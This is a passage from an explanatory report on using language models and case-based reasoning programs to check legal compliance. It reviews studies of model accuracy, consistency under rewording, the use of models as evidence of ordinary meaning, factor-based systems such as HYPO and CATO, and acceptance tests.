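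## Can language models apply a vague standard directly?

A generated rule still has to be precise enough for a program to test, but a language model can compare evidence with the vague standard directly. The user gives it the standard, any official guidance and the evidence, then asks whether the evidence meets the standard and why. For a self-driving car, the prompt might contain the phrase "careful and competent", the draft safety principles and the log of one journey.

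*Rethinking Legal Compliance Automation* (Hassani, Sabetzadeh and colleagues, 2024) argues for using language models instead of older systems that sorted single sentences by fixed rules. In one example, a contract mentions additional protection for buildings, and the next sentence lists what "these measures" include, such as video surveillance. A program that reads only the second sentence can't determine what the surveillance protects. In preliminary tests on data protection contracts, giving models whole paragraphs improved accuracy by as much as 40%.

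Using a language model to apply a vague standard directly is attractive mainly because nobody has to decide in advance which facts matter. A model that reads a description of an incident can take into account that the car braked for a child, which a count of harsh stops would leave out.

Applying a vague standard directly with a language model hides the working definition in the model and the prompt. The one-action and four-part tests gave opposite results for the furniture importer Wattle & Pine, but anyone who reads the two tests can see why. If a model is asked whether the company described its actions to "assess and address" the risks, the answer also depends on how "and" is interpreted, but that interpretation isn't written down and may change with the next version of the model.

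Asking for reasons only partly solves this. Xu and colleagues cite research showing that a model's stated reasoning often doesn't reflect how it reached its answer, so they treat the reasons as claims for a reviewer to check. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) tested whether the legal authorities that models cite affect their answers, and found that models cite authorities more often than they rely on them. On one set of questions, the models engaged superficially with the authority in 70% to 100% of cases. After committing to an answer, they returned to the authority in 3% to 83% of cases, depending on the model. An assessment that quotes the regulator's guidance may therefore depend very little on that guidance.

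### How well do models check compliance?

Auditors compare company accounts with a long list of disclosure requirements. In *Towards Automated Regulatory Compliance Verification in Financial Auditing with Large Language Models*, Berger, Hillebrand and colleagues (2023) tested whether models from that year, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, could do this for the international accounting standards, IFRS. They used 100 requirements, each with passages from a company's report and an auditor's verdict.

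The best overall F1 was about 78%, but a program that always answered "no" would have scored more than 70%, because the auditors had answered "no" for 82 of the 100 requirements. Berger and colleagues praise the largest Llama 2 model for detecting non-compliance, with an F1 of 87.5% on the "no" answers, although always answering "no" would have scored about 90%. The model's published precision and recall imply that it answered "no" more than 95 times.

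An example in a prompt can also implicitly define the standard. Two of the eight prompts contained nearly the same worked example, in which a company must disclose how much its customers owe it beyond the next year. The company says only that all customer debts are due within a year. One prompt labelled this compliant and the other non-compliant. Either label is arguable, because the company implies but never states that the longer-term amount is zero. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 70% with the compliant label and 35% with the non-compliant one. GPT-4's score barely changed, at 70% and 68%.

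A parallel test on German accounting law let the models answer "unclear". The auditors had chosen that answer for 23 of 120 items, but no model identified those cases. An indicator can send doubtful cases to a person only if something first identifies them as doubtful. Berger and colleagues were not confident in off-the-shelf models for this work.

Their results don't separate precise requirements from open ones, but Xu and colleagues' results for Australian modern slavery statements do. Xu and colleagues tested nine criteria, classing approval and signature as simple and the other seven as complex. The table shows F1 scores for some of the nine.

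| Criterion | GPT-4o, with three examples | DeepSeek-R1 | Small model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Signature | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Reducing risk | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Describing risks | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Assessing effectiveness | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Average of all nine | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

GPT-4o averaged 0.74 on the two simple criteria and 0.58 on the seven complex ones. DeepSeek-R1 showed no gap because it did so badly on signatures, one of the simple criteria. A precise requirement can still be hard to check if the evidence is poor. For example, a signature may appear only as a name in text extracted from a PDF.

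The small model has 3 billion parameters, far fewer than the other two, but it was trained on the project's labels and written rules. It did better on describing risks, probably because it had learned how the annotators interpreted that criterion. This is useful to a regulator that shares their interpretation.

One of the model's failures shows that a fluent explanation doesn't establish whether an answer is correct. A joint statement said that the boards of the three companies it covered had approved it. The model answered "yes" and explained that each board had approved the statement directly, but the reference label was "no". The Act allows each company's board to approve a joint statement, so the label may be wrong, or it may concern only part of the quoted passage. A reviewer would have to check the Act and the document to find out.

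*CTRAG* (Roman, Rafferty and Devereux, 2026) tests a system that a large professional services firm tried on real cases. The system answers questions about a company's controls, such as whether staff have assigned roles in a security incident, by finding short passages in the company's documents and giving them to a language model. The data set had 240 questions, 45 documents and pass-or-fail verdicts from compliance analysts. The questions came with guidelines, such as to check that somebody had reviewed the policy in the past 12 months, so people had already made much of the standard precise.

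At first, GPT-4 found at most 30% of the non-compliant controls. Some of its mistakes came from failing companies that did not meet a requirement themselves but relied on a cloud provider that did. The analysts' rule was to pass these companies. Adding worked examples of this rule and others to the prompt raised recall on non-compliant controls to 55%.

The final system found 64 of 75 failures and raised 25 false alarms (85% recall, 72% precision and an F1 of 78%). Much of the last improvement came from a policy decision to count "no evidence" as non-compliance. That is sensible when the duty is to describe something, as under the Modern Slavery Act, but if the duty is to do something, missing evidence may only mean that the company didn't supply the right document. Roman and colleagues report that the system cut reviewers' work by about 60%. The models they tested are now old, so a current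 one might do better, though someone would still have to give it the information about the cloud providers.

### Consistency, agreement and correctness

A model is consistent if it always gives the same answer to the same case, however the user words the question. It agrees with people if its answers match theirs. It is legally correct if its answers match a proper legal reading. A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

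Suppose a regulator uses a model to check whether companies' boards have approved their modern slavery statements. The prompt loosely describes approval as coming from "the board or chief executive". The regulator runs the model 20 times on each of ten invented statements, and asks members of the public whether the company has approved each one.

| What the statement shows | Number | Model, every time | Most of the public | The Act |
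|---|---|---|---|---|
| The board approved it | 5 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Only the chief executive approved it | 3 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| "Our leadership is proud to support this statement" | 2 | Fail | Pass | Fail |

The model gives the same answers every time. Its answers match the public's on eight of the ten statements and are legally correct on seven. The three mistakes come from the prompt, so running the model another thousand times would not reveal them. A lawyer could find them by comparing the prompt with the Act.

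### Does the wording of the question change the answer?

Inconsistency is easier to measure than legal error because it doesn't require knowing the right answer. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) asked models which party should win in 500 hard legal questions, repeating each question 20 times. Claude 3.5 changed its answer at least once on 10.6% of the questions, and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. If a regulator used such a model to decide whether to fine a firm, the outcome would depend partly on chance.

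Changing the wording of the question makes things worse. In *Not ready for the bench* (2025), later retitled *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues asked 15 models whether insurance covered the loss in each of 138 invented disputes. In one dispute, a minor accident damages the satellite navigation system in a driver's car, and the policy covers "car accessories". The researchers worded each question in nine ways. Some versions swapped "yes or no" for "no or yes", and others asked whether the model agreed that the loss was *not* covered.

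Models gave the same verdict on a dispute under all nine wordings in only nine of 2,070 model-dispute pairs. Three models gave the same verdict on every dispute when asked the plain yes-or-no question. When a 70-billion-parameter Llama model had to agree or disagree with a statement, adding "not" to the statement changed its rate of "covered" verdicts by 46 percentage points.

The test was harsh in some ways. Twelve of the 15 models have 8 billion parameters or fewer, and several were not trained to follow instructions. One wording asked whether the model disagreed that somebody was not covered, which would confuse many people. Even without the four most troublesome wordings, though, the models were unanimous only 33% of the time. GPT-4 did much better than the rest, giving the same verdict for at least eight of the nine wordings in about half the disputes.

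Jonathan Choi reached a similar conclusion in *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025). As Purushothama and colleagues describe it, Choi had a model write 2,000 paraphrases of each of five contract disputes and found that various models' answers shifted considerably across them. Some paraphrases changed the wording substantially, so part of the shift may reflect real differences in meaning, a problem the nine fixed wordings mostly avoid.

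Newer models give more consistent answers. A 2026 follow-up by Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider found GPT-5 relatively robust to rewording when it reasoned before answering, although its answers still matched people's poorly. Schneider and Anastasopoulos (2026), summarising the work so far in *Speaking of Language*, say that leading models are less sensitive to framing than smaller ones but can still give an implausible answer to a yes-or-no question. The strongest models of late 2026 may be more consistent than GPT-5, which came out in 2025, but that would not by itself make their answers legally correct.

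A model that gives consistent answers when a question is reworded can still be misled by bad sources. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) gave models misleading legal context and measured how well they kept to what they already knew. Llama 3.1 scored 78%, while GPT-OSS 120B, a larger reasoning model, scored only 43%. The study's tentative explanation is that models trained to reason at length are more prone to rationalise whatever they are given. In compliance, the firm under review often writes the evidence, so a confidently worded but wrong citation in its report could sway the model's assessment.

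Two models can also interpret the same words differently. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) had five models judge whether responses complied with a set of broadly worded rules. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half the cases. A regulator that switches model suppliers may therefore unintentionally change the standard it applies.

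### Do models judge reasonableness as people do?

In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) surveyed 500 people on 25 quantities that the law might judge by reasonableness, such as how long a police traffic stop should take. About half gave the reasonable amount and the rest gave the ideal amount. The researchers then asked 26 models from 2024 and 2025 for the reasonable amounts, 20 times each. They conclude that the models broadly track people's judgements, but some of the models' medians are far from people's.

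| Reasonable amount | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Police traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait for a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Share of a carmaker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Ban on working for a competitor | 6 months | 12 months |

Patel and colleagues see signs here of a tilt toward governments and companies, though they did not design the questions to test for one. The detention figure may have another explanation. US immigration law generally gives the government 90 days to remove somebody after a final order, and the models may have differed from the public because they were recalling that rule.

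The models also varied much less than people. Nearly all of them answered 24 hours when asked how much notice a landlord should give before entering a home for repairs. Patel and colleagues describe this as treating a standard as a rule. A reasonable period depends on the circumstances, since a burst pipe is more urgent than repainting. But the question didn't mention any circumstances, and it required a number without reasoning. The result shows that the models share a default, but not whether they would change it if they knew the repair was urgent.

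Uniform answers can also hide a real dispute. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners and 26 models graded the same 15 answers to Thai bar exam questions. They all agreed where the grading regulation was specific. But the regulation did not specify how serious it was to leave out a decisive citation. On that point two examiners read it leniently and one strictly, and both readings were coherent. Of the 26 models, 22 gave grades in or near the lenient range, and none consistently gave the strict grade. Anyone who saw only the models' grades would have thought the question was settled. Choosing the model that agrees best with a panel also hides the dispute, because it favours the majority's reading.

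Agreeing with the public can make a model a worse guide to the law. In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) repeated earlier experiments on negligence, consent and contracts, using models in place of people. The models' answers followed the human pattern, including where it departs from legal doctrine. In the negligence experiment, social norms affected the models even more than they had affected people. Such answers are useful for predicting a jury, but where they depart from doctrine they would mislead a compliance officer who needs to know the law.

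### Is a model's reading evidence of ordinary meaning?

American judges, though, often do want the public's understanding of a term, because they give words in statutes and contracts their "ordinary meaning". To find it, they have traditionally relied on intuition, dictionaries and sometimes surveys or large collections of text. In 2024 Judge Kevin Newsom, of a federal appeals court, suggested adding language models, in a case about whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping" under a contractor's insurance policy. In a later case, about whether pointing a gun at people means they are "physically restrained", he asked three models for the phrase's ordinary meaning ten times each, according to The Decoder's *Ordinary chatbot answers could be an asset in court judge suggests*.

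Newsom argues that models can predict how ordinary people use words because they learn from an enormous range of writing, from novels to comment threads. The law professors David Hoffman and Yonathan Arbel had already argued for using models to interpret contracts. They say a model doesn't have to be perfectly accurate, only harder to misuse than the alternatives. It is also much cheaper than a survey, which few parties to a small insurance claim could afford. In *Asking GPT for Ordinary Meaning*, McAdams and Engel make the more modest claim that GPT can help if the user prompts it the right way.

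Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025) reply that this rests on a misunderstanding of how the models work. Learning to use a word from millions of examples is different from being able to describe how people use it. Many English speakers use "the" correctly but couldn't state the rule for it. When a model explains what "landscaping" means, it may be drawing on dictionaries and online discussions about the word, which judges can already consult. Waldon and colleagues also showed that small changes to Newsom's questions could reverse the model's answer. A lawyer could therefore try different prompts and show the court only the one that helped. Lawyers can pick among dictionaries too, but there are far fewer dictionaries than possible prompts.

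The two sides interpret similar figures differently. Purushothama and colleagues compared models' judgments with survey answers from more than 1,300 people. GPT-4 predicted the majority view in 83% of the insurance disputes, compared with 61% for a program that always answered "covered". The 83% is generous, because the researchers used the survey answers to choose the best cut-off for GPT-4's scores. In one dispute, a sculptor's bathtub cracks and leaks paint through the floor, and the policy covers a "flow of water from an internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured "covered", but only 17% of people did. Purushothama and colleagues think an error in one case out of six defeats the purpose of using a model.

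A separate study of decided cases, by Martínez, found that GPT-4 gave the same answer as most lay people on 78% of questions. Martínez considers this encouraging because the courts had agreed with most lay people no more often. This is the strongest evidence in favour of using a model, since the realistic alternative is a judge's intuition. However, a judge has to give reasons that a higher court can review, and the sculptor's insurer can't tell from a lower overall error rate whether this case is one of the errors.

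Both sides mostly argue about accuracy. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) questions the underlying assumption that a single correct answer exists. If 55% of speakers would call the trampoline landscaping and 45% would not, usage is divided, and a model that answers "yes" hides this. The judge would still have to decide what to do about the division. Pruss and Allen similarly argue that using models doesn't remove the judge's discretion, because somebody has to choose what to ask and how to use the answer.

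These results suggest that a single chatbot reply is weak evidence of ordinary meaning. A party could strengthen it by publishing every prompt, trying many wordings and showing that the model predicts survey results on similar questions. Schneider and Anastasopoulos suggest a safer use, in which the model generates arguments for and against a reading and the judge assesses them.

For many regulatory standards, even a perfect prediction of public opinion would not show whether the standard is met. Courts have their own tests for "undue hardship", for example, so a model could correctly predict which debtors the public would pity and still be wrong about which student loans a court would cancel.

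## Can past cases restore the context that an indicator drops?

To predict whether a court would cancel a student loan for "undue hardship", a lawyer reads decisions about earlier debtors and looks for the debtors most like the client. A fixed number, such as the poverty line, leaves out most of what those decisions discuss. For about forty years, researchers in AI and law have tried to build programs that compare cases as lawyers do. Such programs could restore some of that context.

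The comparison is difficult because legally similar cases can look nothing alike. Bench-Capon, in *HYPO'S Legacy*, mentions a line of cases in which a scaffold, an elevator, a bottle of aerated water and a coffee urn all counted as relevantly similar to a car because each was dangerous in a way that people couldn't see. A program that compared descriptions of the objects would miss this similarity. Common-law courts, such as those of England and the United States, are supposed to decide similar cases similarly, but Rissland, Ashley and Branting (2005), in *Case-based reasoning and law*, point out that this principle includes no method for determining similarity. Which cases count as similar can depend on which side a lawyer is arguing for.

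### Factors in HYPO and CATO

Edwina Rissland and her student Kevin Ashley built HYPO, the first legal program to reason from real precedents, in the 1980s. It covered US trade secret law, which lets a company sue anyone who misappropriates its confidential information. HYPO had 33 cases and 13 *dimensions*, which are legally relevant aspects of the facts that can favour either side to a greater or lesser degree. For example, a company's claim gets weaker the more outsiders it has told about its secret.

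CATO, which Ashley later developed with Vincent Aleven, replaced the dimensions with simpler *factors*. A factor is a typical pattern of facts that favours one side, and it is either present or absent. CATO has 26 factors, 13 for each side. For example, a bribe to the plaintiff's employee favours the plaintiff, but the absence of a bribe favours neither side. One factor that favours the defendant is a product that anyone could take apart to learn the secret. CATO represents a precedent as a set of factors and the side that won.

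Both programs argue in three steps:

1. One side cites a similar case that its side won.
2. The other side *distinguishes* that case, by pointing to a difference that makes the new case weaker. It may also cite a counterexample, a case at least as similar that went the other way.
3. The first side replies, for instance by finding a party that won despite the same weakness.

Sometimes a precedent leaves no room for argument. Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2025), in *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models*, describe a condition for this that comes from the philosopher John Horty. Let *W* be the factors that favoured the winner of the precedent and *L* those that favoured the loser, and let *W*′ and *L*′ be the factors on the same two sides of the new case. The new case must have the same outcome when

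*W* ⊆ *W*′ and *L*′ ⊆ *L*.

In words, the new case has every factor that helped the earlier winner, and nothing extra on the other side.

### Three precedents and a late report

In the invented example, a company must report a data breach within 72 hours unless it has a "reasonable excuse". The retailer reported late because the responsible employee was in hospital and nobody had briefed a deputy. Suppose courts have already decided three cases, also invented.

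| Company | For an excuse | Against an excuse | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker | Employee suddenly ill | Had reported late before | Excuse |
| Florist | Power cut | Had reported late before | No excuse |
| Garage | Power cut | No deputy briefed | Excuse |
| Retailer | Employee suddenly ill | No deputy briefed | ? |

The retailer's lawyer cites the baker's case, in which an employee was also ill. The regulator says that case is different because nobody had found fault with the baker's arrangements for a deputy. The lawyer replies that the garage had no deputy either and still had an excuse.

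None of the three precedents decides the retailer's case. The retailer has a factor against it that the baker did not have, lacks the power cut that helped the garage, and has no factor in common with the florist. If the employee's illness were the only factor, a court would have to accept the excuse, because the retailer's case would then be stronger than the baker's.

A score gives a different answer. Suppose a programmer assigns a weight to each factor: *i* for illness, *p* for a power cut, *b* for being late before and *d* for having no deputy. The program accepts an excuse when the weight in favour minus the weight against is above a threshold *t*. To match the three decisions, the weights must satisfy

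*i* − *b* > *t*, *p* − *b* ≤ *t* and *p* − *d* > *t*.

The first two conditions imply that *i* is greater than *p*, so *i* − *d* is greater than *p* − *d*, which is already above the threshold. The retailer is therefore excused under every score that fits the precedents. For example, with weights of 4 for illness, 3 for being late before, 2 for a power cut and 1 for having no deputy, the baker and the garage each score 1, the florist scores −1, and the retailer scores 3, so the one undecided case looks like the easiest of the four.

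The score fails because it gives each factor the same weight in every case. A deputy would have been no use to the garage during a power cut, but could easily have covered for the retailer's sick employee. A court could reject the retailer's excuse for this reason without contradicting any of the three precedents, but no set of weights would then fit all four decisions. The programmer could add a separate weight for illness combined with having no deputy, but only after somebody noticed that the combination matters.

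The factor method often doesn't produce an answer. HYPO and CATO present the arguments and, as Bench-Capon notes, leave the user to decide which ones a judge would accept. For a regulator with thousands of late reports, the method would work best as a filter. It could accept or reject the excuses a precedent settles and send the rest to a person, with the arguments on each side.

### What a precedent stands for

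How much a precedent settles also depends on which of its factors the court relied on. In *Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery*, the owner of the recipe for a drink called Lynchburg Lemonade won, although others could easily duplicate the drink. He had taken security measures, and his product was unique. Bench-Capon (2021), in *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions*, observes that the court did not mention uniqueness when it discussed how easy the recipe was to copy. If uniqueness didn't matter to the decision, the case helps any plaintiff who took security measures, but if every factor counts, a defendant can distinguish the case whenever the plaintiff's product is not unique. A program that stores only the list of factors can't tell which reading is right, so somebody has to read the judgment.

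Factors fit less well in civil-law countries, such as Poland and Germany, where the argument is usually about how to interpret a statute. Araszkiewicz (2024), in *Case Frames and Case-Based Arguments in Statutory Interpretation*, gives the example of a Polish tax exemption that depended on "incurring the cost". The tax authority said a company had to have actually incurred the cost, while the taxpayer said documenting it and recording it in the company's books was enough. In 2011 the Supreme Administrative Court agreed with the taxpayer, partly to keep the exemption consistent with accounting rules. A list of facts favouring each side would not show later companies how the court read the phrase or why. Such decisions are generally not binding in civil-law countries, but the highest courts' interpretations are hard to argue against.

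### From hand-coded cases to language models

Researchers began to combine rules with precedents long before language models. CABARET, a program from 1991, applied the US tax rules on deductions for home offices. If a taxpayer met every condition but one, the program could use past cases to argue that the taxpayer met the last condition too, or that it was not necessary.

These programs needed people to read every judgment and record its factors. According to *Towards Supporting Legal Argumentation with NLP* (2024), all factor-based systems relied on this manual coding until Ashley and Stefanie Brüninghaus developed a program that could find factors in text, which they described in 2009.

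Language models may greatly reduce the work this step takes. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (Zhang and Ashley, 2026) tested whether three small open models represent CATO's factors internally. A simple classifier could detect each of the 26 factors in a passage almost perfectly from the models' activations, but a program that looked only at words and pairs of words did nearly as well. The experiment doesn't show how well a model would code a real judgment, because a language model wrote the passages and built each around a single factor, while real judgments often contain several. Experts still wrote the definitions of the factors.

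### Retrieved judgments in Dutch insolvency law

*Machina Pauliana*, the Dutch bankruptcy program written in Catala, divides the work much as CABARET did, and gives its language models past judgments to help them decide the open terms. Boven and colleagues built this part of the system as follows:

1. They started with more than 270,000 published civil decisions and kept the 846 that mention the relevant articles of the Bankruptcy Act.
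2. A program split each judgment into sections, such as the facts and the grounds of the decision.
3. A language model marked which of the open terms each court had ruled on. Compared with 100 judgments labelled by hand, it found 94% of the rulings, and 80% of its labels were right.
4. For each open term in a new case, the system searches only the judgments that rule on that term and retrieves those with the most similar facts and reasoning. It adds any decisions in the same dispute by higher or lower courts, in case an appeal changed the result.
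5. A model reads the retrieved judgments and answers yes or no, with an explanation. The Catala code combines the answers into a verdict.

The ten test cases came from outside this collection. The table shows how many of the system's verdicts matched the court's for each number of judgments it retrieved.

| Judgments retrieved | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Mistral Medium 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 7 | 6 |
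| Five | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Ten | 7 | 6 | 6 |

Retrieving past judgments didn't improve the verdicts. Ten cases are too few to rule out a modest benefit, but a large one would probably have shown up. One possible reason is that the prompts already contained the statute and a summary of the legal doctrine, which courts had developed in those same judgments. Past cases with similar facts also don't help when the outcome depends on procedure. In one of the ten, the court treated the debtor's knowledge as established because nobody had disputed it sufficiently, and all three models got this wrong.

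Even when Boven and colleagues gave the models no retrieved judgments, the models answered separate questions and the Catala code produced the verdict. The study never had a model decide a whole case alone, so its results can't show whether the code made the system more accurate.

The retrieved judgments made the answers easier to check. In one case, GPT-5.5 supported its answer with a 2007 judgment that the court had cited as "somewhat comparable". In the same case, Gemini applied another precedent by analogy to find that a payment had harmed the creditors, while GPT-5.5 distinguished that precedent because the payment corrected a bank's mistake. HYPO was designed to produce this kind of exchange. An insolvency lawyer would learn more from both arguments than from either model's yes-or-no answer.

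### A logic tree for German hate speech

Von Cossel (2026), in *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping*, did compare a combined system with models working alone. Rulemapping is a method in which a lawyer draws a statute as a tree of yes-or-no questions. The study applied it to section 130(1) of the German Criminal Code, which covers incitement to hatred. In simplified form, a post is illegal if

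(it incites hatred **or** calls for violent or arbitrary measures) **and** it targets a protected group or its members **and** it is suited to disturbing the public peace.

A language model answers each question separately, and a program combines the answers. Each question comes with short guidance that a legal researcher compiled from commentaries and court decisions. The system doesn't search for precedents, so the model receives past cases only as summarized in that guidance. Building and refining the tree took seven to eight hours.

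One post in the data called for the extermination of "German potatoes", a derogatory term for ethnic Germans. It calls for violence against a protected national group. But according to a commentary that von Cossel follows, such a post is not suited to disturbing the public peace, because a majority does not face a realistic threat of exclusion. The post is therefore legal under this provision.

The main test used 868 social media posts on which two lay annotators had agreed. Each model also classified the posts alone, once with a one-line prompt and once with a long prompt containing the same legal guidance and an instruction to go through the elements in order. Each cell of the table gives precision, then recall.

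| Model | With the tree | Alone, long prompt | Alone, short prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 86% / 89% | 49% / 69% | 35% / 89% |
| GPT-4o | 83% / 84% | 34% / 99% | 37% / 91% |
| o1 | 80% / 82% | 36% / 100% | 34% / 100% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 48% / 91% | 37% / 93% | 28% / 100% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 75% / 50% | 37% / 94% | 34% / 95% |
| GPT-5 mini | 73% / 14% | 29% / 100% | 33% / 97% |

On their own, the models found nearly all the illegal posts, but about two in three of their flags were wrong. For example, most of them flagged Holocaust denial, which a different subsection prohibits. The tree raised precision for every model. The long prompt contained the same guidance but did not raise precision consistently, so the improvement seems to come from making the model answer each question separately. Neither this study nor the Dutch one provides evidence that material from past cases makes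 a model's answers more accurate.

The paper's abstract reports a recall of 82% to 89% for the tree, but that range covers only the three best models. GPT-5 mini caught only 14% of the illegal posts. A tree is fragile because one wrong "no" to a required element clears the post. If a model recognises each of three required elements 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will catch 86% (0.95³) of the illegal posts. If it recognises each only 52% of the time, it will catch 14%.

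The test may also have favoured the tree. The annotators answered questions about 15 legal elements, and the data set's creators combined those answers with a logical formula, much as the tree does. A legal expert's labels are a better reference, but they covered 102 of the posts, of which only nine were illegal. With the tree, GPT-4o found eight of the nine and raised five false alarms. With only the long prompt, it found all nine and raised 22 false alarms. Von Cossel is affiliated with the Rulemapping Group, and the tests used a commercial version of the method. The models are now old, and newer ones may raise fewer false alarms without the tree.

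### What the published decisions leave out

Both methods need decisions that people can read, and courts often don't publish them. Von Cossel cites an estimate that only about 1% of German court decisions are published. Many disputes never produce a decision. A Dutch insolvency practitioner can undo a transaction by declaration, and a court gets involved only if someone contests it. Settlements also produce no decision explaining what the law required.

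The decisions that remain are therefore a biased sample. Suppose insolvency practitioners challenge 1,000 transactions. In 900, the case is so clear that the other side gives in. The remaining 100 go to court, and the practitioners win half. They were right in 95% of all challenges but in only 50% of the published ones. A program trained only on the judgments would treat routine cases as far more doubtful than they are. It would also have few examples of ordinary conduct, which makes up most of what a compliance check covers.

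Precedents also go out of date. Araszkiewicz lists questions lawyers ask about an earlier decision, such as whether it is too old to matter, too recent to be well established, or still open to appeal. Two valid precedents can require opposite results. In an example from Di Florio and colleagues, one plaintiff won although its product was easy to copy and it had disclosed its secret, while another lost although the defendant had deceived it and it had disclosed nothing. Under Horty's condition, a third plaintiff with all of these factors must both win and lose. Common-law courts would generally follow the more recent decision of the higher court, so a program needs to know each decision's date and court as well as its facts. *Machina Pauliana* adds appeals in the same dispute, but those would not show that a court had rejected the precedent in a different dispute.

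Somebody must also choose the factors, and a program cannot distinguish two cases by a fact that nobody put on the list. CATO's 26 factors could in principle occur in about 67 million combinations (2²⁶), so the precedents will cover only a tiny share of them. Factors also hide differences of degree. "Employee suddenly ill", for example, covers both a week in hospital and a headache. A programmer can record how strongly each factor applies, but Bench-Capon and Atkinson's *Lessons From Implementing Factors with Magnitude* reports that a working program of this kind also needed thresholds and weights, which comparison with past cases was supposed to avoid.

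### Which fields have enough decisions?

The number of past decisions needed in a field depends on how the program uses them. HYPO could build useful arguments from 33 well-chosen cases, but Bench-Capon estimates that fitting a statistical boundary between winning and losing cases would have taken hundreds or even thousands.

Past cases are most likely to help in fields where people often go to court over the same phrase and judges publish their reasons. Examples include tax deductions, insolvency, trade secrets, employment discrimination, US bankruptcy law ("undue hardship") and securities law ("material"). A regulator in one of these fields could test an existing indicator by applying it to past cases and checking whether its results match the courts' decisions.

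The method is much less promising for suspicious transactions, because banks' reports are confidential and no court reviews the ordinary decision not to file one. Australian courts have had little to decide about modern slavery statements, because the government has only now proposed penalties for breaking the existing duties. Self-driving cars are an intermediate case. British courts have long judged whether human drivers were careful and competent, and many of those decisions would apply to a car that follows too closely or ignores a cyclist. But each decision concerns one driver on one occasion, so past cases are of little use for judging a software fault that makes every car in a fleet repeat the same rare mistake.

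## Which procedures keep an indicator close to the law?

Where courts have decided few cases, a team writing an indicator needs other ways to keep it close to the law. Several procedures can help, such as reading the statute in a fixed order and recording which clause each test came from. Researchers have measured the effects of only a few.

### Reading the statute before coding it

After the copyright experiment, in which three coders translated the same sections very differently, Alice Witt's team set out a procedure it calls legal alignment. It follows the method Australian courts use to interpret statutes:

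1. Read the provision and pick out its key words and conditions.
2. Read it in the context of the whole Act, including definitions and headings, and consult outside material such as case law.
3. Work out Parliament's purpose, which an Act often states near the beginning.
4. If the meaning is still unclear, apply the canons of construction, which are presumptions that courts use when reading statutes.
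5. Return to the text, decide whether its legal meaning differs from its ordinary one, and start writing the code.
6. Run acceptance tests, which are cases with known legal outcomes.

Easy provisions don't need every step. For example, the *Copyright Act 1968* specifies that a reference to "a Parliament" covers the state parliaments as well as the national one, and a coder can interpret that provision from its text, context and purpose.

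The procedure mainly helps a team notice when it has left out something the law makes relevant, or added something the law doesn't mention. Both draft tests for modern slavery statements have such a fault, and a team that followed the procedure would probably have rejected them. For example, the one-action test reads "assess and address" as "assess or address". Australian courts generally assume that every word in a statute has a purpose, which counts against that reading.

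The phrase "including due diligence and remediation processes" is harder. In Australian statutes, "including" normally introduces examples, so other kinds of action count too. But lawyers who went through all six steps might still disagree about whether a company must describe both examples.

The Copyright Act has a similar list. The matters a court must consider when deciding whether somebody authorised an infringement "include" three named in the Act, so a program that checked only those three would miss anything else the court might find relevant. Besides marking such terms for a person to interpret, Witt's team suggests labelling the program's output "potential copyright infringement" so that users don't mistake it for a legal finding.

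In the experiment, legal alignment revealed faults that remained after tidying the code, such as an obligation that one coder had written as a plain fact. But the same team designed and applied the procedure, and they did not compare coders who followed the steps with coders who didn't, so the experiment can't show how many mistakes the procedure prevents.

### Acceptance tests

The lawyer who approves a reading of the law may not be able to read the code. In their work on the GDPR, Bartolini, Lenzini and Santos explain that turning a legal text into logical formulas can build in an interpretation, so legal experts need to check the formulas, but they are unlikely to know the notation. Acceptance tests avoid this problem because a lawyer can write them in ordinary language. Each test describes a case and the result the program should give.

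Here are three tests for "reasonable excuse", using the invented 72-hour rule and the invented court decisions about it.

| Facts | Expected result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Baker: responsible employee suddenly ill, company had reported late before | Excuse | A court accepted it |
| Florist: power cut, company had reported late before | No excuse | A court rejected it |
| Retailer: responsible employee suddenly ill, no deputy briefed | Refer to a person | No decision settles it |

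A program that accepts only a fire, flood or power cut fails all three tests. The weighted score that fitted every precedent passes the first two, but it excuses the retailer by a wider margin than anybody else, so only the borderline test reveals its fault. Until a court decides a borderline case, "refer" is the right answer, and any other result implies more certainty than the law supports. Teams can therefore include borderline cases in the tests even though these cases have no agreed answer.

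Australia's "robodebt" scheme shows the value of simple tests. Welfare payments depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but the program took annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. The program would calculate her income as A$500 in every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing, and flag her as overpaid. One test case with uneven earnings would have exposed the mistake. The government raised hundreds of thousands of wrongful debts, and a class action ended in a settlement worth more than A$1.8 billion.

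Passing a few tests is weak evidence that a program is accurate. A program that gets 5% of cases wrong still has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of passing all 20 of 20 randomly chosen tests. Tests are more useful when a lawyer picks cases that are likely to break the program, such as exceptions, missing facts and amounts exactly on a threshold. The invented debtors that exposed errors in the student-built bankruptcy tools were tests of this kind.

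The tests also need a source of expected results. Witt's team had copyright case law to draw on, although it ran only preliminary tests. For modern slavery statements, a lawyer would have to supply the expected results. The tests would then check only whether the code matches that lawyer's reading, which could itself be wrong.

### Rewriting a rule until its readers agree

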